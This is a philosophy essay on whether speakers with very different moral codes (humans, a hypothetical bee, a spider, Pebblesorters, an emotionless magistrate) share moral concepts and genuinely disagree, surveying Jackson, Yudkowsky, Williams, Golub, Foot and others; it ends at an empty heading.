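Horgan and Timmons argued in 2009 that accounts like Jackson's fail the Moral Twin Earth test. Elliott and Isserow, who call such accounts analytic naturalism, think the accounts can pass it even if the two communities mean different things by their moral words. In their examples, Sonya, from Earthrealm, says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano, from Outworld, says that it is not. Elliott and Isserow grant for the sake of argument that both statements are true, because each speaker uses "obligatory" for a different property, but they deny that this makes the dispute merely verbal.

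In their view, two people can disagree in content without expressing their disagreement. Suppose "conscious" means "able to speak" on Outworld. Kano says that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and Sonya is horrified. They have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree about torturing beings that are conscious and can speak. If "torture" had meant "play with", they would have had no disagreement.

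The dispute about charity is supposed to resemble the one about conscious beings. Because Sonya thinks giving is obligatory, she also thinks there are usually weighty reasons to give that have nothing to do with self-interest, and that people who don't give have probably failed to do what they had most reason to do. Kano presumably denies both claims. Neither claim seems to require a moral concept, since purely self-interested people who never thought about morality could still weigh different kinds of reasons against each other. So Sonya and Kano can have conflicting beliefs even if they have different moral concepts.

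But perhaps they also mean different things by "reason". Elliott and Isserow reply that the same solution then applies to that word. If two communities connect their talk of reasons to the rest of the world in similar ways, but apply it to different acts, their views will probably have conflicting implications outside ethics. For example, Sonya may expect anyone who understands what charities do to feel guilty about not giving, while Kano expects them to feel no guilt, and at most one of them is right.

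This reply works less well for the bee. The human may at first assume that anyone who really understood the killing would recoil from it, and the bee that anyone who really understood the hive would feel guilty about sparing a brother. These assumptions conflict, but both speakers can correct them by learning some psychology. They will then agree that humans recoil from the killing and bees don't, but still draw different conclusions about what the bee has most reason to do. If "reason" also means what each species would accept on reflection, those conclusions may not contradict each other either. To show that the well-informed human and bee have conflicting beliefs, Elliott and Isserow need the two to share a concept of a reason, and something other than each species' own reflection has to explain how the two share it.

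Elliott and Isserow have a more convincing answer to the charge that their view is chauvinistic. Horgan and Timmons say that if analytic naturalism is true, creatures with a different folk morality couldn't have our moral concepts. But if Sonya understands how her own morality connects obligation with blame, reasons and action, she can also understand a morality that connects them differently, since otherwise she could never question her own. So a human could learn the bee's moral word and apply it perfectly, just as he could learn which heaps are correct.

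### Chappell's objections

Chappell thinks two people can disagree about morality even if no further information would change either person's mind. In his example, Bob is against abortion and Jane is in favour of it. On Yudkowsky's theory, they apparently don't disagree about whether it is wrong. Chappell thinks they do, because both are trying to conform to a standard outside themselves, and either might fail. Members of a radically different species could be trying to do the same. If there is no such standard, Chappell would say that morality doesn't exist, rather than look for something else for moral words to refer to.

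Chappell also objects that Yudkowsky's theory makes people strangely infallible. If "right" refers to whatever my deepest values favour on reflection, I can know that my deepest values are right without knowing what they are. But Chappell thinks I can still sensibly wonder whether they are right.

Yudkowsky answers that people have no direct access to what their values imply, so they can't be sure that any particular moral judgement is right. He also thinks the intuition that Bob and Jane disagree could be wrong. People who argue about which standard they *should* follow must already mean the same thing by "should", and he thinks an agent with sufficiently different values would mean something else by it. The experiments with Jim and the alien give his view some support, since participants were confident that the two disagreed but much less confident that one of them had to be incorrect.

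Yudkowsky says less about infallibility. Chappell accepts that people can be wrong about what their deepest values are, but objects that the values themselves might be wrong. Yudkowsky says he once wondered whether the belief that human happiness is good was as self-serving as the belief that slavery is just. He now thinks he was relying on moral knowledge even then, because we can question any of our values, but only by using our other values. If he had known nothing about morality, he would have had no reason to prefer avoiding self-serving beliefs to doing whatever Emperor Ming says.

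That is a good reason to think nobody can step outside all their values at once, but it doesn't show that the values are right. A human who meets the bee may well wonder whether his species is in the same position as hers, with deep convictions that evolution happened to produce and that reflection only makes more consistent. On Yudkowsky's theory, he can be sure that his deepest values are right, but the bee can be equally sure that hers are "right" in her sense. Lewis considered a similar way of tying value to our actual dispositions, and thought it made this sort of worry harder to express without removing it.

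### Would the bee change her mind?

Sidgwick thought that a superior bee would want a milder solution to the population problem. Suppose he was right, and the bees, after hearing every argument, would decide to raise fewer brothers instead of killing them. The bee is then wrong by her own standard when she calls the killing a duty. If humans would reach the same conclusion, the human is right to tell her so, and they disagree in content. If Darwin was right to doubt Sidgwick, and no argument would move the bees, then on Yudkowsky's and Jackson's accounts the two species' words refer to different things. The translator could hear exactly the same things today in either case.

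The answer also depends on what counts as an argument. The bee once spared a brother and regretted it, so she thinks of her fondness for a brother as a temptation. If the human describes the brother's death so vividly that she relents, he will say she has finally understood what she was doing, but she may later say he took advantage of a weak moment. According to *The Meaning of Right*, a speaker's own standard determines what counts as an argument for her, so the bee might be entitled to discount his description much as we would discount the effects of a pill. Lewis's ideal conditions would require her to imagine both the death and the hungry hive as fully as possible. She could therefore be mistaken on one account and not on the other.

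The order in which she hears the arguments might matter too. If bees become merciful when they first hear about the brothers' suffering, but go on killing when they first hear about famine, there may be no single answer that they would accept on reflection. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says people have an ideal morality only to the extent that extrapolating from their present values is coherent. If there is no such answer, the bee's word would have no definite reference when she applied it to surplus brothers.

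The bees seem more likely to go on killing. Reflection is good at removing factual mistakes and inconsistencies, but the bee's view of surplus brothers has no obvious ones, and her concern for the hive is as deep as the human's concern for his brother. If Yudkowsky is right about meaning, the human could teach her what he means by "wrong" and prove to her that killing a brother is wrong in that sense. She could accept every step of the proof, as the human accepts that 1,957 is not a "correct" number of pebbles, and still see no reason to spare the brother.

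## If moral words get their meaning from blame and choice

The bee who accepts the human's proof but still kills her brother has learned a word that doesn't affect what she does. Her own moral word affects whom she blames and what she chooses, as "wrong" does for the human. If moral words get their meaning from such effects, the translator was right to pair her word with "wrong", even though the two speakers apply them to very different acts.

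Theories of *conceptual role semantics* hold that a word's meaning depends on the part it plays in a person's language and thinking. They look for meaning in what people do with a word, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* explains. A standard example is "and". Someone who accepts "It is raining and it is cold" can infer either half, and someone who accepts both halves can infer the whole. Anyone who reasons this way with a word means "and" by it, even if she is often wrong about the weather.

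Truth-Max is also a usage-based account, but it gives the most weight to what people apply a word to, so the human and the bee end up with different meanings. People also act on their judgments that something is wrong, for example by blaming someone or changing their plans. Two communities could act on these judgments in exactly the same way without agreeing about a single act. So a usage-based account can give very distant speakers a shared meaning, as long as it bases meaning on this practical use.

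### Wedgwood's rule

Ralph Wedgwood's *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) applies this idea to ethics, arguing that a moral term's role in practical reasoning gives the term its meaning and determines which property it stands for, if any. Hare also tied the meaning of "good" to its use in praise, but he concluded that the meaning lay in an attitude, whereas Wedgwood thinks a term's practical role can determine a property for it to stand for.

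According to Williams, Wedgwood's first suggested rule for "wrong" is that anyone who judges an act morally wrong must also judge that not doing it is better, all things considered. (Wedgwood also considers weaker rules, on which other considerations can outweigh moral wrongness.) The human and the bee both follow this rule. The human judges that killing a brother is wrong and concludes that it is better not to kill him, while the bee judges that sparing a brother is "wrong" and concludes that it is better not to spare him.

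A rule they both follow could still favour one property over another, much as the rules for using "and" settle what it means. Inferences with "and" are all safe only if the whole sentence is true exactly when both halves are. Similarly, "wrong" might stand for whichever property makes it correct to move from "this is wrong" to "it is better not to do this". Suppose it really is better to spare surplus brothers. Then the bee's word can't refer to damage to the hive. Sparing a brother does damage the hive, so her rule would lead her from a truth to the false conclusion that it is better not to spare him.

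Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, reply that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". They argue that, on one reading of what competence with a moral word requires, his account gives no warrant for assigning the word a normative property. The example of the brothers shows why one might worry about this, since the rule favours a property only given a fact about what is better, and the bee would deny that fact. Williams accepts that the argument needs help of this kind and sets out exactly what it needs.

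### From blame to wrongness

Williams wants to explain referential stability, the thesis that any concept with the practical role of wrongness refers to wrongness. To keep the argument concrete, he assumes that this role concerns blame. Judging that an act is wrong makes a person blame whoever did it, unless there was an excuse, and judging that it is not wrong stops her from blaming them. He also assumes, with Kant, that acts are wrong when they violate the categorical imperative, which forbids acting on a principle that one could not will everybody to follow. Readers who favour another role or moral theory can substitute their own.

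He also needs a theory of what determines the content of a person's beliefs and desires. They can be assigned to her in countless ways, and he holds that the correct assignment is the one that best accounts for how she is disposed to act, given her experience. It isn't enough for the beliefs and desires to fit together. David Lewis showed that for any sensible interpretation there is a deviant one that fits just as well, on which the person has normal opinions about her immediate surroundings but no opinions or desires about anything farther away. Someone could also have consistent desires and want nothing but a saucer of mud.

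So Williams follows Lewis in looking for the interpretation that makes a person reasonable in what she believes and wants as well. He explains this as being *reason-responsive*, or responding as one should to good reasons. Dogramaci calls the approach Rationality-Max. It differs from Truth-Max because reasonable people can be wrong about a great deal, so the correct interpretation may make many of their beliefs false.

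Williams's example is Sally, who learns that Harry cheated in his exams and that he voted tactically in an election. She has a concept, W, which she applies to the cheating but not to the voting, and she blames Harry only for the cheating. The argument that W refers to wrongness goes like this:

1. Sally's concept W has the blame role.
2. The correct interpretation of Sally is the one that makes her most reason-responsive overall.
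3. That interpretation also makes the link between W and blame as reasonable as possible. Williams calls this assumption *conceptual role determinism*. In effect, nothing else about how Sally uses W outweighs the link with blame.
4. A reason-responsive person who judges that an act is wrong and unexcused will blame the person who did it. Judging that the act has some other feature won't directly make her blame them, unless every act with that feature is wrong.
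5. A reason-responsive person who judges that an act is not wrong will not blame anyone for it. Judging that it lacks some other feature won't directly stop her, unless every wrong act has that feature.
6. So W refers to a feature that all wrong acts have and no other acts have, and this is wrongness.

The fourth step excludes the property of failing to produce the most happiness. If Kant was right, some acts with that property aren't wrong, and it would be unreasonable to blame people just for doing one. But the fourth step does not exclude properties that are too narrow, such as deceiving people out of self-interest. Every such act may be wrong, so it would be reasonable to blame people for doing one. The fifth step excludes these narrow properties. If W meant deceiving people out of self-interest, Sally could judge that tactical voting isn't W without ruling out that it was wrong for some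 other reason, so it would be unreasonable for her to stop blaming Harry.

None of these steps depends on what Sally thinks makes an act wrong. Even if she were a convinced utilitarian, W would still refer to violating the categorical imperative. A utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about killing one innocent person to save many therefore contradict each other. By the same argument, the lone bee who opposes killing brothers could be right, even though nearly all of her sisters use the word differently.

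### Sally and Suzy

Williams makes Sally a utilitarian. She thought about real and imaginary cases, argued about them with people she trusted, weighed the evidence, and concluded that acts are wrong when they fail to produce the most happiness. On his assumptions this is false, but she was reasonable to believe it. She blames people for such acts because she has inferred that the acts are wrong. Her theory and her habit of blaming people for what she thinks is wrong are both reasonable, so the resulting blame is reasonable too.

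We could make Sally's theory true by interpreting W as failing to produce the most happiness. But then she would be blaming people directly for something that isn't a good reason to blame anyone. On Williams's account, we shouldn't make her less reasonable just to make her more accurate.

Suzy blames people the way Sally does, but treats utilitarianism as true by definition. She moves straight from "this fails to produce the most happiness" to "this is W", and nothing could make her stop. It is unreasonable for her to apply W this way if it refers to wrongness, and unreasonable to blame people for W if it refers to failing to produce the most happiness. Williams sees no principled way to decide which fault is worse, so he concludes that Suzy's concept doesn't determinately refer to wrongness. He therefore limits referential stability to people for whom the third step holds.

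He thinks such cases are rare, and compares Suzy's concept to "tonk", a connective that philosophers invented to show that not every set of rules gives a word a sensible meaning. The rules for "tonk" let you infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B", so you can get from "Snow is white" to "Pigs can fly" in two steps.

### How ordinary people reach their verdicts

Dogramaci thinks that Suzy is ordinary. Her way of reasoning leads to views like those of Jeremy Bentham, who held that utilitarianism was true by definition, whereas reasoning with "tonk" leads to chaos. Most people have never worked out a moral theory as Sally did. A meat-eater looks at a pork chop and thinks it is fine to eat, without consulting a theory. A homophobe who condemns gay sex probably doesn't reason from his religious doctrines, though he may mention them if pressed. Horgan and Timmons didn't say that everyone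 on Moral Twin Earth had weighed the evidence and consulted friends, either. If real disputants resemble Suzy, it is indeterminate whether they contradict each other.

These examples show that people often reach moral verdicts without reasoning. But Suzy's inference is also immune to any objection, and Dogramaci leaves this out on the ground that no inference really is. The immunity matters because somebody can jump to a conclusion and still be open to correction, and most people seem to be more like this than like Suzy. For example, people who give up meat for moral reasons often say that they used to be wrong about it, not that they have changed what they mean by "wrong". Williams also says that a person doesn't need a theory to be in Sally's position, provided that her particular moral judgements are reasonable.

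Dogramaci has a stronger objection to that proviso. Elizabeth Harman argues that ordinary people's false moral beliefs are often unjustified, even if they have thought hard and honestly and listened to people they had reason to trust. Kieran Setiya thinks the basic evidence for a moral view consists of non-moral facts, such as the fact that an act harms someone. If he is right and utilitarianism is false, Sally's belief went against her evidence, however carefully she reached it. Her way of applying W is then unreasonable, so she is not so different from Suzy.

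Alternatively, moral intuitions might be our evidence, and different communities' intuitions might contain different concepts. Each community's most reasonable beliefs would then use its own concepts. Dogramaci points out that the blame role has only an "exit" rule, about what to do once you have judged an act wrong. If the role also included an "intro" rule, about how to reach that judgement from moral evidence, two communities could blame in the same way and still have different concepts. He doesn't endorse any particular theory of moral evidence, but Williams's argument depends on a theory that allows people to easily be both wrong and reasonable.

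Without such a theory, the argument has an awkward consequence in the case of slavery. Many people would say that slave owners who thought cruelty to slaves was permissible were unreasonable as well as mistaken, because the evidence was in front of them. But on Rationality-Max, the more unreasonable they were, the less clear it is that they were talking about wrongness.

### The Klingon and the bee

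Williams considers Sarpek, a much stranger speaker than Sally. He is a Klingon whose moral code is about preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity, and he blames a woman called Theresa for being kind. His verdicts about immorality differ so much from ours that we agree only by accident. The question is whether interpreting Sarpek as thinking that Theresa's kindness was *wrong* makes him more reasonable.

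Williams describes the case in three ways and does not choose between them. Perhaps Sarpek's upbringing and experience were so misleading that he ought to judge as he does, and to blame Theresa too. His word then refers to wrongness, as Sally's does. Perhaps both the judgement and the blame are unreasonable, because everyone has good reason to think that kindness isn't wrong. He may then be like Suzy. Or perhaps the judgement is reasonable but the blame isn't. In that case he can't be fully reasonable, because he has to judge badly, blame badly, or stop blaming people for what he thinks is wrong. No other interpretation would free him from this problem, so Williams thinks his word still refers to wrongness.

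The bee's position is very similar. Her sisters have told her since she was young that sparing a surplus brother is "wrong", she knows what happens when the stores run out, and she felt terrible after letting one brother go. If this makes her judgement reasonable, her word refers to wrongness, and she and the human disagree in content. The translator's count no longer decides what her word refers to. This interpretation makes her habit of blaming reasonable, even though more of her remarks turn out false.

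Williams's argument does not show that the bee is the one who is mistaken. She probably is if Kant was right. But if the correct moral theory puts the group's survival above its members' lives, the human is mistaken, because his word refers to a property that killing a surplus brother doesn't have.

But the bee may also resemble Suzy. If natural selection has fixed the step from "this damages the hive" to "this is wrong" so firmly that no argument could alter it, her word may have no determinate reference. The human's horror at killing a brother may be just as firmly fixed. This doesn't threaten the reference of his word if killing a brother really is wrong, because he then applies the word and blames people reasonably. So if two species have equally rigid instincts, only the species whose instincts happen to be morally right is certain to refer to morality with its moral words.

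### Reasons that depend on an aim

The fourth and fifth steps are about any reason-responsive agent. Williams openly assumes that moral reasons are *categorical*, meaning that they apply to agents whatever their aims. Boyd and another naturalist, Peter Railton, think that moral reasons depend on aims, although these aims are deeply rooted in human nature.

Williams says that if they are right, a weaker version of the argument still works. Its steps would apply only to agents with a certain aim, which he calls T. The conclusion would be that W refers to wrongness for every agent who has T and uses W in the blame role. Utilitarians and Kantians can both have T, so they can still contradict each other. The twins on Moral Twin Earth probably have T too, since they differ from us only in how readily they feel guilt and sympathy.

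It is much less clear whether the bee has aim T, and Williams doesn't specify what T is. Suppose it is to live with others on terms that give weight to each individual's life. The human has this aim, but the bee, who regards any individual as expendable, does not, so the argument doesn't apply to her. That alone doesn't show that her word refers to something else, which would take a parallel argument starting from her own aim. If her aim is the good of the hive, she may have reason to blame her sisters for exactly the acts that damage it. The same steps would then show that her word refers to damage to the hive, and she and the human could both be right.

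Suppose instead that T is the aim of living in a community that holds together. Both species have this aim, so both words refer to the same property, and the two speakers contradict each other about killing brothers.

On either version of the argument, two speakers can refer to the same thing however much their opinions differ. Different basic concerns don't prevent this if moral reasons are categorical, but they may if moral reasons depend on aims. The human and the bee have different basic concerns, so Williams's argument can show that they contradict each other only if the bee has reasons that don't depend on what bees care about.

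### A spider who never blames

Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) point out in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?* that if the same practical role always gave words the same reference, humans could have genuine moral disagreements even with intelligent spiders. A spider might think and talk as well as a human but live alone. She might use the word "out" to guide her choices, so that when she judges that eating her mate would be "out", she doesn't eat him. But she would never feel guilty or resent other spiders who eat their mates.

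Her word is not used to assign blame, so Williams's argument doesn't apply to it, even if moral reasons are categorical and she shares every human aim.

We could try Wedgwood's rule instead, since judging that something is "out" does lead the spider to conclude that it is better not to do it. Williams invites readers to make substitutions like this, but warns that the new premises have to be true. One of them would be that if a feature of an act directly leads a reason-responsive agent to conclude that it is better not to do it, then every act with that feature is wrong. This is hard to believe, since you can reasonably decide against an act just because it would get you killed for nothing, without thinking it immoral.

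The argument would therefore support a broader meaning for "out", such as what one has most reason not to do. In this sense, it might be "out" for the spider to leave her web unrepaired before a storm. Williams mentions John Skorupski's view that reasons to blame people for an act bring with them reasons not to do it, which might connect the two roles. But even if one always has most reason not to do what is wrong, many foolish acts are not wrong. If the spider says that eating her mate isn't "out", she contradicts a human who says that she has most reason not to do it. She also contradicts a human who calls it wrong, but only if she always has most reason not to do what is wrong.

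If reasons depend on aims, she may not even be doing what she has most reason not to do, because she may want to eat him.

### Whether a role can pick out a property

Schroeter and Schroeter think the whole approach relies too heavily on practical role. They mainly argue against what Matti Eklund calls *Referential Normativity*, the thesis that if two words have the same normative role by convention, this alone guarantees that they have the same reference.

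The argument starts with a glutton who thinks about pizza constantly and arranges his life around getting it. Nobody would interpret his word "pizza" by looking only at its effect on his choices. If he lost interest in pizza, he would still use the word for flat bread with tomato sauce and cheese. People may treat "right" differently, changing what they call right when their priorities change. That could justify giving more weight to the effect on choices when interpreting "right" than when interpreting "pizza", but only because of how those particular people use the word.

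To test the thesis fairly, the Schroeters invent a word, "N", whose meaning depends only on its practical role. A speaker may call an act N only if they deliberate about it, choose it and feel about it in certain favourable ways. Anne calls acts N when they are selfless and charitable, Beth when they are cruel, Chris when they satisfy his current whims, and Doug when they involve eating pizza. They live in separate communities whose members mostly agree with them. According to Referential Normativity, all four must be talking about the same property.

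Suppose "N" refers to the property of maximizing happiness. A word's meaning should help to explain how people think and act, and the Schroeters argue that this interpretation might help to explain Anne but is useless for the other three. Meaning should also set a standard for using the word correctly, and the Schroeters think this standard has to come from the speaker's own practice. John Dalton, an early atomic theorist, wrongly thought that atoms were indivisible, but he was still talking about atoms because he was trying to explain experiments on real substances such as tin oxides. Democritus had a similar theory more than two thousand years earlier but no experiments, so nothing he did makes his word refer to atoms rather than molecules. Similarly, nothing in the rule for "N" makes it refer to maximizing happiness.

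It doesn't help to add that people use "N" in logical arguments, or that they collect information about what is N and try to keep it consistent, as they do with "gold". This would make "N" look like a word that refers to something, but it would not determine what it refers to.

The point about explanation is less damaging than it looks. We can explain why the bee kills her brother by saying that she thinks it is wrong to spare him, even if what she thinks is false, just as Dalton's false belief helps to explain his theory. The translator needs to know what the bee believes about wrongness, whether or not those beliefs are true.

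The point about standards is more serious. Williams would answer that facts about what it is reasonable to blame people for determine what a word with the blame role refers to, as tin oxides did for "atom". But Dalton handled the tin oxides himself, whereas Beth may never have responded to a good reason for blame. Schroeter and Schroeter add that Williams has to treat the rule about blame as something like a definition, while treating people's methods for finding out what is wrong as irrelevant to what they mean. They consider this a very strong assumption about how people understand their words.

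### Golub: shared reference as a moral question

Camil Golub, in *Normative reference as a normative question*, accepts that a concept's practical role doesn't pick out a property in any ordinary way, and argues that it doesn't have to. He wants an account on which people can apply the same moral concept to very different things, concepts with the same practical role have the same reference, and what is wrong doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, attitudes or customs. He tests each account on a community with Sarpek's code of honour.

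David Brink's later theory comes close. Brink suggests that people who use moral words intend to pick out whatever makes an act justifiable to others, so they can mean the same thing while being badly wrong about what that is. But Golub asks what makes it true that members of the honour community intend this, given how little their judgements resemble ours. The same question arises about the bee, who doesn't try to justify anything to her brothers. Golub also rejects Williams's account, because on it the honour community's many errors would be some evidence, even if outweighed, that its members aren't talking about wrongness, and he thinks the errors should not count as evidence of that at all.

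His own view, which he calls *quasi-naturalism*, combines naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural properties, with expressivism, the view that moral claims express attitudes. In the version he uses, "Genocide is wrong" expresses disapproval of acts that have a certain property, together with a belief that genocide has that property. For a utilitarian the property might be failing to produce the most happiness, and for an egoist it might be going against his own interests. They have the same concept because their states of mind are of the same general kind. The bee has this concept too, since she disapproves of acts that damage the hive and believes that sparing a brother is one of them.

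Golub then treats the question of what "wrong" refers to on Moral Twin Earth as the moral question of which acts are wrong there, which we answer by doing moral philosophy. This relies on *deflationism*, the view that calling a claim true only makes the claim again, and that talk of reference is similarly undemanding. He also explains objectivity through attitudes. We disapprove of child abuse even when we imagine a world in which we approved of it, and we express this attitude when we say it is wrong whatever anyone thinks.

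On this view the human can say that he and the bee are talking about the same thing, that killing a brother is wrong, and that it would be wrong even if every human came to approve of it. Unlike Williams, he doesn't have to show that the bee has any reason to agree. But the bee can say the same about sparing a brother, which she disapproves of as firmly as he disapproves of killing one. Each can claim objective truth and accuse the other of misapplying a shared word. As on Sayre-McCord's view, a translator can't find out what the word refers to without taking a side. Golub accepts this, and also accepts that people can be almost completely ignorant of what their own moral words refer to. He thinks moral words differ from others in this respect because their main function is practical.

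Golub also considers communities in which judging an act wrong has only a weak connection with anger, or none. He prefers to say that any difference in role makes a different concept, because if similar roles were enough to make two concepts the same, a long series of small differences could connect concepts whose roles were nothing alike. He thinks people whose concepts have similar roles can still disagree about a common subject. The spider's "out" affects choice as the human's "wrong" does, but it isn't connected with blame. If she decides to eat her mate and the human wants to stop her, they are in practical conflict. They also have a common subject if "out" has enough of the role of "wrong", but Golub doesn't say exactly how much is enough.

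## How different an agent can be and still have moral concepts

A spider who uses the word "out" to guide her own choices, and never blames anyone, may not have a moral word. If she doesn't, she and a human can want different things, but they can't have a moral disagreement in which one is right and the other is wrong. Some philosophers think a moral word has to be about certain subjects, such as harm. Others think its users need a certain psychology.

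Four agents will help test these ideas. The first two are the bee and the spider. The third is a Pebblesorter, who wants heaps of the correct size for no further reason. Suppose she is furious with anyone who builds a heap of 91 pebbles and feels terrible if she builds one herself. The fourth is a magistrate from a species without emotions, so she has never felt anger, guilt or pity. She says that killing a brother is wrong because of what it does to him, she sentences people who do it, and she would never do it herself.

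### Rudeness and hedgehogs

In *Moral Arguments* (1958), Philippa Foot argued against Stevenson and Hare that people cannot decide for themselves what counts as evidence of right and wrong. Stevenson thought that giving reasons in ethics means stating beliefs that may cause an attitude, so two people can share every belief, have opposite attitudes, and both be beyond criticism. Hare thought that moral arguments rest on general principles, such as "stealing is wrong", which people in the end simply accept or reject. Foot pointed out that nobody describes other subjects this way. A man who had heard all the evidence that the earth is round could not just ask why he should believe it.

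Foot's main example is the word "rude". It condemns behaviour, as "wrong" does, but it applies only to behaviour that causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Suppose a man says that it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, though he doesn't think that this offends anyone. According to Foot, he is using the word "rude" but does not think that slow walking is rude, just as someone on a hard wooden chair can say that he is sitting on a pile of hay without believing it. The man also couldn't treat slow walking exactly as other people treat rudeness. He could scold children for it, but he couldn't apologize for doing it himself, because he would have to admit that he offended nobody.

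Foot thought that moral words have rules of this kind too, though she left the exact rules to further work. She did not know what it could mean to call something a duty without trying to show why it matters. She also denied that a character trait could be a virtue because of the harm it does. Without such rules, a ban on looking at hedgehogs by moonlight could be a basic moral principle, even if the people who obeyed it admitted that it was pointless.

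One might object that this defines morality in a way that favours our own code. Foot replied that if the rules exclude a real moral system, we have the rules wrong and should correct them. Nietzsche said he wanted to increase suffering, but she counts him as a moralist because he connected suffering with strength and individuality, rather than recommending it for a reason such as the lines it puts on people's faces.

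The bee can easily explain why it matters that surplus brothers die, because otherwise the hive will starve. If someone objects that the sting harms the brother, she can reply that famine would harm many more bees. The spider has a harder time giving such reasons because she thinks only about her own web and meals. In Foot's view, anyone who counts only harm to himself as harm has left the moral discussion, like someone who calls a common policy "best" and later announces that he meant best for himself.

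The Pebblesorter seems to be in the same position as the people with the rule about hedgehogs. If someone asks her what harm a heap of 91 does, she can only repeat that it is incorrect. She would have a better answer if incorrect heaps made Pebblesorters ill, the way rotten food makes humans ill. But the Pebblesorters in Yudkowsky's fable never give a reason like this.

Mary Midgley suggests a looser test in *Is Moral a Dirty Word*. She hypothesizes that the word "moral" mainly marks a certain kind of seriousness and importance, and that any link between morality and human happiness exists because happiness is so important. People who fight a nuclear war over heaps take them seriously. But Midgley's explanation of the link seems to require that happiness really is important, not just that people treat it that way. So a human who thinks heap sizes don't matter could accept her hypothesis and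 still deny that "correct" is a moral word.

### The moral fixed points

*The moral fixed points* (Cuneo and Shafer-Landau 2014) extends Foot's idea from "rude" to "wrong". It lists ten examples of propositions that any reasonably complete moral system for beings like us must include. Two of them are that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation and wrong to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you. Others are that there is some moral reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice, and that other people's interests sometimes matter more than one's own. "Wrong" here means *pro tanto* wrong, which is to say that there is a moral objection to the act but something else might outweigh it.

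Cuneo and Shafer-Landau consider these propositions, the "fixed points", conceptual truths. They hold that the concept of wrongness, by its nature, applies to recreational slaughter. In their view, someone who rejects one fixed point is to that extent an incompetent moral thinker, and someone who rejects many isn't thinking about morality at all, though they don't try to specify how many that takes.

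The bee does surprisingly well on this test. She doesn't kill for fun, and she puts the hive's interests above her own. She might deny having any reason to help a surplus brother in distress, but she can accept the other nine propositions, and the list doesn't include the claim that it is wrong to kill a brother to save food. So she and the human can both be competent moral thinkers and still disagree about whether killing him is wrong. But the Pebblesorter applies the word "correct" only to heaps, so she can't learn anything from the list about what is correct.

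The phrase "beings like us" covers only beings that are mortal, have bodies, can form friendships, and have some empathy and sympathy. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau include it to allow for bizarre possibilities, such as a world where people who are killed soon regenerate, so that killing them might not even be *pro tanto* wrong. The magistrate has no sympathy, so she isn't one of these beings. She accepts all ten propositions anyway, but the theory leaves open whether a code for her species would have to include them.

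Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also say that Nietzscheans and Kantians who disagree about how to act aren't really having a moral disagreement. Foot, by contrast, thought any criteria that excluded Nietzsche's system from morality must be wrong. The more content philosophers put into the concept of wrongness, the fewer real moral disagreements they will find, even among humans.

In *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, Evers and Streumer (2016) compare the fixed points with a religious claim. A Christian may think that no faith counts as Christianity unless it teaches that God rewards benevolence. But because there may be no God, concepts alone guarantee at most that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Similarly, the concept of wrongness guarantees at most that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. Someone who thinks that nothing is wrong can accept this without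 confusion.

Evers and Streumer argue that "Recreational slaughter is wrong" needs an "if", although the conceptual truth "Unmarried men are bachelors" does not. An unmarried man is a bachelor whatever else is true of the world, but recreational slaughter is wrong only if there is such a thing as wrongness. They concede that a system without the fixed points may not be a moral system. So even if they are right, the list of fixed points could still help us decide whose words are moral.

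Evers and Streumer also imagine an anti-moralist with a concept they call "wrong-anti". It motivates her and leads her to blame people, just as the concept of wrongness does for us. But she takes it to be a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to *stop* people from slaughtering others for fun. If we tell her that people should be guided by our concept, she can reply that they "should-anti" be guided by hers. Evers and Streumer describe her as lacking the concept of wrongness. For Williams, her concept's role in blame would count in favour of saying that she has it, though he would presumably hesitate because she treats her verdicts as true by definition.

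### Guilt, sympathy and cooperation

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard argues that to think an act morally wrong is, roughly, to think that it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. On his view, someone who says that a feeling makes sense expresses her acceptance of norms that permit it. This account doesn't specify which acts people may feel guilty about, so the Pebblesorter can satisfy it, but the spider can't because she has no use for norms about guilt or anger.

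It is harder to say whether the magistrate has moral concepts. Gibbard requires people to accept norms for these feelings, which isn't the same as having them. If she lived among humans, she could learn when guilt makes sense for them, much as a colour-blind person can learn which tomatoes are red. But if everyone she knew were like her, she would have nobody to learn it from. She and her neighbours would still condemn killing, punish it, and explain what it does to the victim. Gibbard could say that they have views about how to live but no moral views in his narrow sense. It seems more natural to me to say that they think killing is wrong.

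Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), distinguishes inhibitions from prohibitions. Creatures that love their neighbours may never want to hurt them, and so may never think that hurting them is forbidden. Sympathy therefore isn't enough for moral judgement. On Joyce's account, people who make moral judgements treat them as applying to everyone, whatever their aims, and don't think that anyone can opt out. The judgements are mainly about how individuals treat each other, and they imply that wrongdoers deserve punishment. Joyce includes guilt as well, but describes it as an important way for "creatures like us" to regulate their conduct, which leaves open the possibility that a different kind of agent could make moral judgements without feeling guilt.

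Joyce's conditions exclude the spider if "out" only tells her how to get what she wants. The Pebblesorter satisfies some of the conditions, because she thinks that everyone must build correct heaps and that those who fail to do so deserve punishment. But the size of a heap has little to do with how individuals treat each other.

Joyce also thinks that moral judgement probably evolved because it helped our ancestors cooperate. This would explain why humans have moral concepts, but it doesn't follow that only creatures who need to cooperate can have them. A man stranded alone on an island can still feel guilty about a friend he betrayed. A predator that has always hunted alone might come to think it wrong to let her prey suffer. The spider lacks moral concepts because she never thinks that anyone else's life gives her a reason to do anything, not because she lives alone.

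Limits on feeling may also limit what moral judgments can be about. In a second essay, "Moral Beliefs", Foot argued that people can be proud only of something that they see as in some way their own, and as an achievement or an advantage. A man couldn't be proud of the sky unless he had some strange belief about it, such as that he was holding it up. If guilt is similar, the Pebblesorter feels guilty about her heap of 91 only if she thinks that she has done something bad, and her word "incorrect" may not mean "bad". But people who have left a strict religion can feel guilty about working on a Sunday, even if they no longer think that it harms or offends anyone. People can apparently feel guilty about a wider range of things than they can feel proud of.

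### Agreement in judgements

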